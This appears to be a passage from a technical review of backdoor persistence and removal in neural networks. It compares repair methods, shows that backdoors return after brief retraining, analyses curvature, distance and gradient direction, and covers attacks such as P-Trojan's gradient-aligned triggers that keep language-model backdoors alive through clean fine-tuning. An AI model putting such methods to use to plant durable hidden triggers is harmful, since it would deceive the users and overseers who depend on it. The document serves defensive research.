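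EP pastes the real trigger onto a tenth of the fine-tuning images and keeps their correct labels. The backdoored model misclassifies these images, so unlike clean images, they keep producing gradients until the backdoor stops working. Trigger reconstruction does the same with an estimated trigger, but Min and colleagues argue that the estimate misses some of the features the backdoor uses.

They describe the rise in backdoor error along the line as a barrier between two basins. Some rise is unavoidable, since ASR is near 100% at one end and near zero at the other, so the useful information is where the rise happens. As with SBL, that position is a fraction of the line rather than a distance. Suppose the backdoor fails one unit away from the backdoored model. A repair that moves two units reaches that point at $t=0.5$, and one that moves five units reaches it at $t=0.2$. But a two-unit repair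 could also reach the point of failure at $t=0.2$ if it moves in a direction where the backdoor fails after 0.4 units.

EP may also resist the backdoor's return because it trained the model not to change the label when the trigger is present, and a handful of triggered images has to undo that training. After retraining, the EP model's ASR for the blended trigger was lower than that of the clean network, which had never seen the trigger before. Distance from the backdoored model may explain only part of this difference.

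### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed a repair that should end as far out as EP without needing the real trigger. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) trains on clean images and on images with reconstructed triggers, all correctly labeled, but it computes each gradient at a point closer to the backdoored model:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\theta_B-\theta}{\|\theta_B-\theta\|}\right).$$

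Each update steps a distance $\rho$ from the current weights $\theta$ toward the backdoored weights $\theta_B$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $\theta$. The shifted point is a weighted average of $\theta$ and $\theta_B$, with $\theta_B$ contributing a fraction $\rho/\|\theta_B-\theta\|$. If the repair has moved the model a distance of 5 from $\theta_B$ and $\rho$ is 0.5, this fraction is 10%.

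An example with one weight shows why this pushes the model farther out. Suppose the backdoored model is at $w=0$ and triggered images stop producing a gradient once $w$ reaches 1. Ordinary training stops there, at the edge of the basin. With $\rho=0.5$, PAM computes the gradient at $w-0.5$. When $w=1$, that point is 0.5, which is still inside the basin, so PAM keeps moving until $w=1.5$, a distance $\rho$ past the edge.

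A larger $\rho$ gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy, as the results for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 show.

| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

A user can't measure the last two columns. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ to keep clean accuracy above a threshold, such as 92%.

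Across the four triggers in the earlier CIFAR-10 table, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%, compared with 93.52% for EP. Results were similar on two other network designs and on CIFAR-100. They were worse on Tiny ImageNet, where average ASR reached 7.48% after retraining, with 14.26% for the image-specific trigger, and clean accuracy dropped by almost five points. The paper's summary, an average ASR below 4.5% on all three datasets and an accuracy loss of around 2%, is therefore slightly too favorable.

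PAM resembles SAM but shifts the weights toward the backdoored model instead of in the direction that increases the loss. Min and colleagues tried SAM with the same kind of reconstructed triggers, and after retraining, all four backdoors returned with attack success rates (ASRs) of at least 92%. With PAM, none exceeded 8.31%. This suggests that seeking a flat region is less effective than moving away from the backdoored model. The comparison is harder to interpret for the blended trigger because SAM left its ASR at 42.49% before retraining.

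### A harder set of triggers

PAM did much worse when Zhu and colleagues tested it in their 2026 work on adversarial unlearning. They ran the return test on ten CIFAR-10 backdoors, including several whose features overlap heavily with those of ordinary images. BI-BAU is their own repair, which uses the two Fisher terms. The table shows averages for the version that doesn't need the attacker's label.

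| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger, correct labels | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| Pruning sensitive neurons | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| Trigger reconstruction | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| Adversarial unlearning (SAU) | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |

After PAM, the attack success rate returned to 82.50% for a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass, and to about 70% for two clean-label triggers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the reconstructed triggers, which are least accurate when the backdoor shares features with the clean task. That explanation is incomplete, because the rate for the simple patch returned to 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in Min and colleagues' experiment.

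SAU reduced an ordinary patch backdoor to 3.00% here, but retraining brought it back to 96.90%. In the earlier tests of SBL, SAU seemed to remove the patch backdoor completely. Nobody has reported the same retraining test on an SBL model that SAU repaired, so it is unclear whether that backdoor was really gone.

Even training on the real trigger didn't always prevent a backdoor from returning. The reflection backdoor still returned to 70.80%. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models resist the return test, but their results for individual triggers don't include a clean model, so the reflection trigger may simply be easy to learn.

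The BI-BAU experiments also tested the method's parts separately on four backdoors. Plain adversarial training reduced ASR to 5.32%, but retraining raised it to 65.67%. Adding the terms that steer the altered images and the weight changes toward the backdoor lowered ASR after retraining to 6.82%, but reduced clean accuracy by about four points. Adding only the terms that protect clean accuracy raised ASR after retraining to 74.62%. A repair that preserves the model's old behavior also seems to leave it close to the backdoor.

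An internal measure might reveal superficial repair without retraining. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes a backdoor existence coefficient, which compares the activity of backdoor-related neurons in the repaired and backdoored models. The coefficient stayed high after various repairs although ASR was low. But it doesn't reliably predict whether the backdoor will return. In Zhu and colleagues' version, where a lower score means less of the backdoor remains, SAU and BI-BAU scored 0.1765 and 0.1764 on a backdoor triggered by warping the image, but their ASRs after retraining were 96.10% and 12.80%.

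### How much of the return depends on distance

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training examples, supports the link between distance and return. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to CIFAR-10 classifiers to remove 500 unusual training images. With several methods, accuracy on those images fell to about 50%, the level of a network that had never trained on them. Further training on *other* images from the original training set then brought accuracy back to nearly 100%, while the network that had never trained on the 500 images stayed near 50%. Ngo and colleagues similarly found that faded watermarks came back during training on clean data.

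Siddiqui and colleagues found that methods which moved the weights farther generally resisted this return better. One of their most resistant methods adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on the remaining images. Another directly maximizes the weights' distance from the original model. A third method creates a high ridge of loss on the line between the original and modified models but doesn't move the weights as far, and it gave less protection. They concluded that distance predicts resistance better than the loss along that line does. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

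In language models, however, distance isn't sufficient. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of added weights that people share separately from the model. One repair finds the main direction in which a trigger shifts the adapter's outputs and removes it from the adapter. This reduced ASR from 60.4% to zero, but one training pass over five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. The clean base model was still at zero after one pass and reached 100% after two, so measuring ASR only after the second pass would not have shown a difference between the models.

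How quickly the backdoor returned depended on how much of the adapter's response to the trigger was left. When Fu and Gao repeated the removal until about 12% of that response remained, ASR stayed at zero after the first pass. Their most direct test of distance used an adapter trained only on harmless data, which had an ASR of 41.7% after two passes. They then rotated its weight changes at random, which altered their direction but not their overall size. ASR after two passes rose to 100%, the same as for the clean base model, so the protection had come from the direction in which the weights had moved rather than the distance.

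Two other studies from 2026 suggest the same. *Distance Is Not Enough* treats the concentration of a weight change as a better guide than its total length to whether a language model will relearn what it was made to forget. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that pruned vision-language models regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50 poisoned examples. The backdoor returned much more slowly in models whose repair had removed the directions it used. That comparison did not include a clean model, so it is hard to tell whether the repair removed the backdoor completely.

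### Would a wide basin make superficial repair more likely?

If everything else stays the same, widening the backdoor basin should leave a repaired model closer to the basin's edge. Suppose a repair moves the model three units in some direction. If the basin ends after one unit, the model finishes two units beyond the edge. If an attacker widens the basin to 2.5 units, the same repair still lowers the attack success rate, but the model finishes only half a unit beyond the edge. At 3.5 units, the model stays inside the basin and the repair fails. So at some intermediate widths, the backdoor seems to be gone but is easy to recover.

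This is an inference, because none of these studies ran the return test on a backdoor trained for flatness. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) provides the nearest evidence. It extended the line from a backdoored model through its fine-tuned version and beyond. For three of four backdoors, the backdoor loss was still low at the fine-tuned model but rose sharply a little farther along the line, while the clean loss barely changed. In those three cases, fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early.

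Their repair, D3, therefore maximizes the distance from the backdoored weights while keeping the clean loss below a limit. It measures that distance only in the final linear layer, to avoid overfitting the small clean dataset, and it fixes the overall size of those weights. Otherwise D3 could increase the distance by scaling them all by the same factor, which would leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

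Wei, Liu and Zha then let the attacker train with SAM at three radii, assuming that a larger radius gives a flatter backdoor. The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 immediately after repair. The first row comes from separately trained models without SAM.

| Attacker's SAM radius | Patch: fine-tuning | Patch: FT-SAM | Patch: D3 | Blended: fine-tuning | Blended: FT-SAM | Blended: D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
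| No SAM | 1.48% | 2.28% | 0.74% | 96.11% | 11.61% | 0.22% |
| 1 | 26.30% | 17.74% | 0.76% | 71.80% | 72.71% | 0.14% |
| 2 | 33.01% | 36.34% | 0.72% | 83.42% | 82.80% | 1.22% |
| 3 | 71.24% | 54.79% | 1.24% | 82.17% | 91.93% | 2.74% |

The patch results fit the inference well, because the same repairs left more of the backdoor in place as the attacker's radius grew. The blended results fit the inference for FT-SAM but not for plain fine-tuning, which had failed even without SAM. The result for a third trigger, which warps the image, changed much less, from 15.88% to 21.38% after fine-tuning.

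D3 removed all of these backdoors as measured by ASR, but the return test gives reason to doubt that measure. Since D3 rewards distance only in the last layer, the earlier layers may still compute most of the features the backdoor needs, and a few triggered images might then be enough to reconnect them. Retraining D3's repaired models at each SAM radius would show whether flatter backdoors return sooner.

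## Testing the explanation: curvature, distance and direction

Wei, Liu and Zha assumed that training with a larger SAM radius gives a flatter backdoor, but did not measure the curvature. Most work on durable backdoors makes a similar assumption. Pham and colleagues argue for it most explicitly, in an appendix that uses a second-order approximation to explain why fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors planted with sequential backdoor learning (SBL). Their argument considers the curvature of the loss and the distance the weights move, but leaves out the direction they move, which may matter as much as either.

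### The second-order bound

Write $L_0$ for the loss on the attacker's mixed set of clean and poisoned images. The weights are $\theta_0$ after the mixed stage, $\theta_B$ at release and $\theta_F$ after the user's fine-tuning. Pham and colleagues bound the rise in $L_0$ over the attacker's clean stage and again over the user's fine-tuning:

$$L_0(\theta_B) - L_0(\theta_0) \le \tfrac12\lambda_0\,\|\theta_B-\theta_0\|^2, \qquad L_0(\theta_F) - L_0(\theta_B) \le \tfrac12\lambda_B\,\|\theta_F-\theta_B\|^2 .$$

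Here $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_B$ are the largest Hessian eigenvalues of $L_0$ at $\theta_0$ and $\theta_B$. The paper argues that SAM brings both close to zero, so the loss barely rises and the backdoor survives.

Suppose the backdoor breaks when the loss has risen by 0.7, which is roughly $\ln 2$, the lowest loss at which the model can assign a triggered input a label other than the attacker's. For a curvature of $\lambda$, the bound then guarantees survival up to a displacement of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.7/\lambda}$. This is 0.12 for a curvature of 100 and 1.18 for a curvature of 1, so an attacker has to cut the curvature by a factor of 100 to extend the guaranteed distance tenfold.

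The bound doesn't predict what happens beyond that distance, because it uses only the highest curvature. A sharp backdoor can survive a repair that moves the weights a long way in directions of lower curvature.

The inequality also requires the gradient of $L_0$ to be zero at the starting point. This assumption is reasonable at $\theta_0$, where the attacker has just minimized $L_0$, but less so at $\theta_B$, because the clean stage minimizes a different loss. If a gradient of length $g$ remains, a displacement of $r$ can raise the loss by as much as $gr + \tfrac12\lambda r^2$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the loss can rise by 0.7 within a distance of 0.78, compared with 1.18 when the gradient is zero.

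Another problem is that $L_0$ mostly measures performance on clean images. If a tenth of the mixed set is poisoned and the clean part of the loss stays level, a rise of 0.7 in the backdoor loss adds only 0.07 to $L_0$. For a curvature of 1, the guaranteed distance is then 0.37. Fine-tuning may also lower the clean part of the loss, which would offset some of the rise in backdoor loss and make $L_0$ understate the damage to the backdoor.

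The second inequality doesn't support Pham and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning makes "only a tiny change in the model's parameters", because it limits the rise in the loss for a given displacement, not the displacement itself. Their measurements of small gradients during fine-tuning are better evidence. Under plain gradient descent, the displacement is at most the learning rate times the sum of the gradient lengths over all steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, gradients of length 0.1 can move the weights by at most 1, while gradients of length 1 can move them by up to 10. Small gradients can protect the backdoor in this way only if they stay small throughout fine-tuning, but the contrast that Pham and colleagues emphasize is in the early stage.

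### Where the quadratic approximation fails

The second-order approximation describes the loss near the starting point. It can be badly wrong at the distance where the backdoor fails, especially when the model initially produces the backdoor output with very high confidence.

In a simple example, a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the trigger raises the score of the attacker's label above that of the correct label by $uv$. The backdoor loss is $\ln(1+e^{-uv})$. At $u = v = 3$, the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 99.99%, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is about 0.0021. With this eigenvalue, the formula above gives an allowable displacement of about 26. But reducing $u$ to zero, a displacement of 3, makes the two labels equally likely. The largest eigenvalue at that point is about 2.4, more than a thousand times its starting value.

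Low curvature at the released weights may therefore reflect little more than the backdoor's high confidence. Many conventional backdoors have an attack success rate (ASR) near 100% and probably have high confidence too, so their backdoor loss could also look flat at its minimum.

Curvature can change along a path in real networks as well. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) followed low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers. The loss had no barrier along these paths, but the largest eigenvalue and the trace both rose sharply and came down only near the ends. A short fine-tuning run doesn't follow such a path, but the result suggests that the curvature at one end may not describe the whole path.

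ASR can hide these changes. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and measured the share of coding problems it solved. That share fell from 0.88 to 0.74 as the noise grew to 0.004 per weight, then dropped to zero at 0.006. A score based on the probabilities of the answers changed smoothly. A plot of ASR could likewise show a flat basin with steep walls even though the backdoor loss is rising steadily.

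### Three losses that papers call flat or sharp

Defenders' sharp backdoored models and attackers' flat, durable ones are compatible if the descriptions refer to different losses. Three losses are involved.

| Loss | Inputs | Labels | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | Ordinary | Correct | FT-SAM and FIP flatten it during repair |
| Backdoor loss | Triggered | Attacker's | Gan and colleagues flatten it to protect a watermark |
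| True-label loss | Triggered | Correct | Karim and colleagues' analysis includes it |

The mixed stage of SBL flattens a weighted average of the first two. In the introduction to their 2024 paper, Karim and colleagues describe backdoored models as sharp with respect to the clean distribution, but their analysis also includes the true-label loss.

In the two-weight model, the loss around a confident backdoor is flat when computed with the attacker's label but sharp when computed with the correct one. With the correct label, the loss on the triggered input is $\ln(1+e^{uv})$. At $u = v = 3$, the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is about 1.0, nearly 500 times that of the backdoor loss at the same weights.

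This could reconcile Karim and colleagues' sharp models with attackers' flat ones, but it doesn't explain why some backdoors last longer than others. If conventional and durable backdoors are both confident, both could be flat in the backdoor loss and sharp in the true-label loss. The difference in durability would then have to come from the shape of the backdoor loss farther from the trained weights, or from something other than its shape. The maps in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* suggest that conventional backdoors in language models have narrower basins, but nobody has reported all three losses for the same set of conventional and durable models.

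The distinction also does not explain why smoothing barely protected the backdoor in Karim and colleagues' test, while SAM alone was enough for Pham and colleagues' backdoor to survive FT-SAM. The two tests used different smoothing methods and different repairs, and without curvature measurements it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

### Sharpness depends on the scale of the weights

Even for a single loss, two models that compute the same function can have very different curvatures. Take a model $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$ that should output 1 when $x = 1$, with the loss

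$$L(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac12\,(w_1w_2-1)^2 .$$

The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give a loss of zero and compute the same function. At every minimum of this loss, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. It equals 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, so the second-order bound allows a displacement of 0.84 from the first point and 0.12 from the second.

Dinh and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the same problem arises in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of the next layer by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change both the largest eigenvalue and the trace. A reported difference in sharpness between two backdoored models could therefore reflect how their weights are distributed across layers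 rather than how hard the backdoor is to remove.

Rescaling can increase sharpness without limit, but it can't always reduce it. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) derives lower bounds on the sharpness of minima in linear networks and uses a product of single weights to illustrate how these bounds grow with depth. In the example above, the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is never below 2. If the model multiplied ten weights instead of two, the lowest possible value would be 10. Eigenvalues from networks of different depths are therefore hard to compare, even when both have well-balanced weights.

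One correction measures each weight's change as a fraction of its size. This multiplies the Hessian's entry for weights $i$ and $j$ by $|w_i||w_j|$, and the largest eigenvalue becomes 2 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. FT-SAM scales its perturbations the same way. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) instead measures how evenly the total curvature is spread over the eigenvalues, a quantity that doesn't change when all of them grow by the same factor. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) proposes a measure based on how simple the boundary between classes is. In its test on a small network, Dinh and colleagues' rescaling changed the eigenvalues but not this measure.

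The last two measures are meant to predict accuracy on new data. They may be less useful for predicting whether a backdoor survives, because how far a repair must move the weights depends on the size of the curvature as well as its distribution.

Unadjusted curvature may still be worth keeping. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradients too, so the objection applies equally to gradient-based training. Suppose that new data requires the product $w_1w_2$ to be 1.1 instead of 1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the product from 1 to 1.002 if the weights start at $(1, 1)$, but to 1.100 if they start at $(10, 0.1)$. The two models initially compute the same function, but the same fine-tuning step changes the second model's product fifty times as much. Their difference in curvature therefore matters for this repair, though it might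 not for one that adjusts each step to the size of the weight. A fair comparison has to measure curvature and displacement in the same units, chosen to suit the repair.

### The direction of fine-tuning

If the weights move a distance $r$ in a direction $q$ of length 1, the second-order change in the backdoor loss is

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx r\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}}^\top q \;+\; \tfrac12 r^2\, q^\top H_{\text{bd}}\, q .$$

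The first term depends on whether the movement goes uphill or downhill. The second depends on the curvature along the direction of the repair, which may be far below the maximum curvature.

Chen and colleagues' measurements show that distance can mislead when direction is ignored. Qwen2.5-7B kept its ordinary abilities under random changes with a total length of about 251. Fine-tuning on general instructions moved it by only 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate. The developer's later version, which lies in one of the harmless directions, was 152 away. Fine-tuning on harmful examples, which quickly damages safety behavior, moved the model by 0.071, the shortest distance in the comparison.

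Their theoretical guarantee holds in every direction, so it covers a much shorter distance. It applies to copies of the model with random noise in their weights, as in Bansal and colleagues' watermark certificate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight and the noisy copies score 90% on average, the guaranteed score falls to 61% after a displacement of 0.003 and to 2% after 0.01. All the fine-tuning runs above moved the weights farther than 0.01.

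Moving a model's weights in a particular direction can also harm one behavior and spare another. Chen and colleagues computed the direction in which training on deliberately insecure code would push the model, and compared it with the direction for secure code. Safety behavior broke down much sooner along the insecure direction, while general knowledge held up about equally well along both. A repair could damage a backdoor as selectively if the user knew which direction to take.

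#### Comparing models at the same distance

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to testing flatness with distance held fixed, though for ordinary language ability rather than a backdoor. They pretrained small GPT-2 models, with 127 million weights, using several methods, then measured the loss at set distances from the pretrained weights on web text similar to the pretraining data. In the table, "noise training" adds fresh random noise to the weights at every training step, and "dropout" adds random noise to the network's internal activity. Lower numbers are better.

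| Pretraining method | Loss at start | Random noise, distance 394 | Code fine-tuning, distance 1.7 | Code fine-tuning, distance 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AdamW) | 3.05 | 7.41 | 6.24 | 8.07 |
| SAM, small radius | 3.07 | 6.62 | 6.08 | 8.21 |
| SAM, large radius | 3.08 | 5.01 | 3.38 | 5.55 |
| Strong dropout | 3.23 | 3.72 | 5.08 | 7.87 |
| Noise training | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.45 | 5.18 |

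Fine-tuning on code that moved the weights a distance of 1.7 doubled the ordinary model's loss but barely affected the models trained with large-radius SAM or weight noise. Since the distance was the same, these methods must have reduced the damage per unit of movement. This is some of the best evidence that flatness can protect what a model has learned. SAM with a small radius gave almost no protection, which is a reason to doubt that SAM makes a backdoor durable regardless of the radius.

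The same results are evidence against using random noise as a stand-in for fine-tuning. Noise of length 169 raised the ordinary model's loss only to 3.29, whereas fine-tuning on code raised it to 6.24 at a hundredth of that distance. Chen and colleagues describe the damage from random noise as an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning, but that bound fails here when the two are compared at equal distance. The ranking of the methods also differs between noise and fine-tuning. Strong dropout protected the model from noise nearly as well as noise training did, but at the longer fine-tuning distance it was barely better than ordinary training.

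### Gradient alignment as a rival explanation

Flatness protects a backdoor by limiting the curvature term. P-Trojan, an attack by Cui and colleagues, targets the gradient term instead. It is designed so that clean fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that also lowers the backdoor loss. If this works, the backdoor could survive a large change in the weights without a flat basin.

A clean gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$, which changes the backdoor loss by about

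$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}}^\top\nabla L_{\text{clean}} \;+\; \tfrac12\eta^2\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}^\top H_{\text{bd}}\nabla L_{\text{clean}} .$$

Suppose both gradients have length 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature of the backdoor loss along the step is 10. If the cosine similarity of the gradients is 0.2, the backdoor loss changes by $-0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03$, so the backdoor weakens. If the similarity is 0.6, the loss changes by $-0.06 + 0.05 = -0.01$, and the same clean step strengthens the backdoor.

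The attacker looks for trigger tokens (the words or word fragments a language model reads) that make the two gradients as similar as possible. The attacker then plants the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on clean and triggered examples, with no term for flatness in the loss.

#### How well the aligned triggers last

Cui and colleagues tested three small language models. The attacker poisoned a film-review task so that the trigger produced the reply "sorry, I cannot answer that." The user fine-tuned each model first on clean film reviews, then on mathematics and coding problems. For the two larger models, the second round also included 2,000 clean film reviews to keep them from forgetting that task.

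The most useful comparison is with a trigger that the attacker optimized only for low backdoor loss, because it separates the effect of alignment from the effect of optimizing the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Model | Trigger optimized for | At release | After film reviews | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 91% | 15% |
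| | Alignment | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | Alignment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | Alignment | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The aligned triggers lasted far longer, even though both kinds started at 100% ASR. But backdoors with the same ASR can have different losses, so the aligned ones may also have started with a lower loss. Cui and colleagues don't report the backdoor loss, its curvature or how far the weights moved.

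The paper reports gradient similarity for two triggers. A trigger made of rare words had a similarity of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. The P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. The paper describes the lower figure as a conflict between the tasks, but it is still positive. To first order, clean training should have strengthened that backdoor too, only more slowly. The drop must therefore come from curvature, from gradients that changed during fine-tuning, or from a difference between the measured similarity and the one that matters.

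#### Gaps in the alignment argument

Such a gap is quite likely, because their formula compares gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's final layer, while fine-tuning uses gradients with respect to the weights. For one clean and one triggered example passing through a layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix, the similarity of the weight gradients equals the similarity of the output gradients times the similarity of the inputs $h$. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, the weight gradients have a similarity of 0.3. If the two inputs are perpendicular, the weight gradients have a similarity of zero, however well the output gradients align.

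Cui and colleagues support the attack with a bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta+\delta) \;\le\; L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G\cos\phi .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest allowed displacement, $\beta$ acts as a limit on curvature, $G$ is an upper limit on gradient length, $\upsilon$ is a positive constant and $\cos\phi$ is the gradient similarity. The bound contains a curvature term, so alignment and flatness could work together. Even with perfect alignment, the bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only when $\Delta$ is at most $2\upsilon G/\beta$.

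The derivation overstates how much alignment helps, because it replaces the gradient lengths with their upper limit. A confident backdoor has almost no gradient. In the two-weight model at $u = v = 3$, the backdoor loss gradient has a length of about 0.0005, so the first-order term is tiny however closely the gradients align. Alignment may matter more once fine-tuning has begun to weaken the backdoor. The backdoor gradient then grows, and if it still points the same way as the clean gradient, further clean training would lower the backdoor loss again.

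The results when the user left out the film reviews are consistent with this. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, fine-tuning on mathematics and code alone reduced ASR to 67% and film-review accuracy to 80.83%. With the 2,000 clean reviews included, ASR was 100% and accuracy 87.79%. The reviews supply the gradients that the attacker aligned the trigger with. But they may also have kept the weights closer to their old values, which would favor an explanation based on distance.

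Freezing some of the weights also kept ASR at 100%, but the model solved only 9.80% of the coding problems, compared with 45.80% after full fine-tuning. Limited movement of the weights seems enough to explain why the backdoor survived here, since the model had barely learned the new task.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would vary flatness and gradient alignment independently, then compare the models at equal displacement. It would need four backdoored versions of one network, covering each combination of an aligned or unaligned trigger and training with or without flattening of the backdoor loss. All four should start with the same backdoor loss, since models with an ASR of 100% can differ greatly in confidence. They should also have weights of similar size in each layer, so that differences in scale aren't mistaken for differences in sharpness.

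Before fine-tuning, the researcher would check whether training had produced the intended difference in flatness by measuring the largest eigenvalue of the backdoor loss's Hessian and the loss's curvature along the clean gradient. The researcher should compute gradient similarity over all the weights, and measure it again during fine-tuning because it may not last.

The researcher would then train each model on the same clean data in steps of fixed length, saving copies at the same set of distances from the starting weights. Without this control, a model with small gradients could keep its backdoor just because its weights barely moved. The researcher would record the backdoor loss and ASR at each distance. They would also make a second set of copies by changing the starting weights by the same distances in random directions, much as Fu and Gao did when they rotated an adapter's weight changes.

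If flatness protects the backdoor, the flattened models should have a lower backdoor loss at the same distance along the fine-tuning path, whether or not their triggers are aligned. If alignment protects it, the aligned models should have a lower backdoor loss along that path at equal curvature, but not in random directions. If models that are both flat and aligned have an advantage larger than the two separate effects combined, that would suggest the mechanisms reinforce each other.

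The same experiment should include the four models from Pham and colleagues' comparison of SAM and the clean stage. If the clean stage works only by keeping the user's gradients small, its benefit should disappear once fine-tuning has moved every model the same distance. If some of the benefit remains, the clean stage must also have changed the backdoor loss around the model or the direction of fine-tuning.
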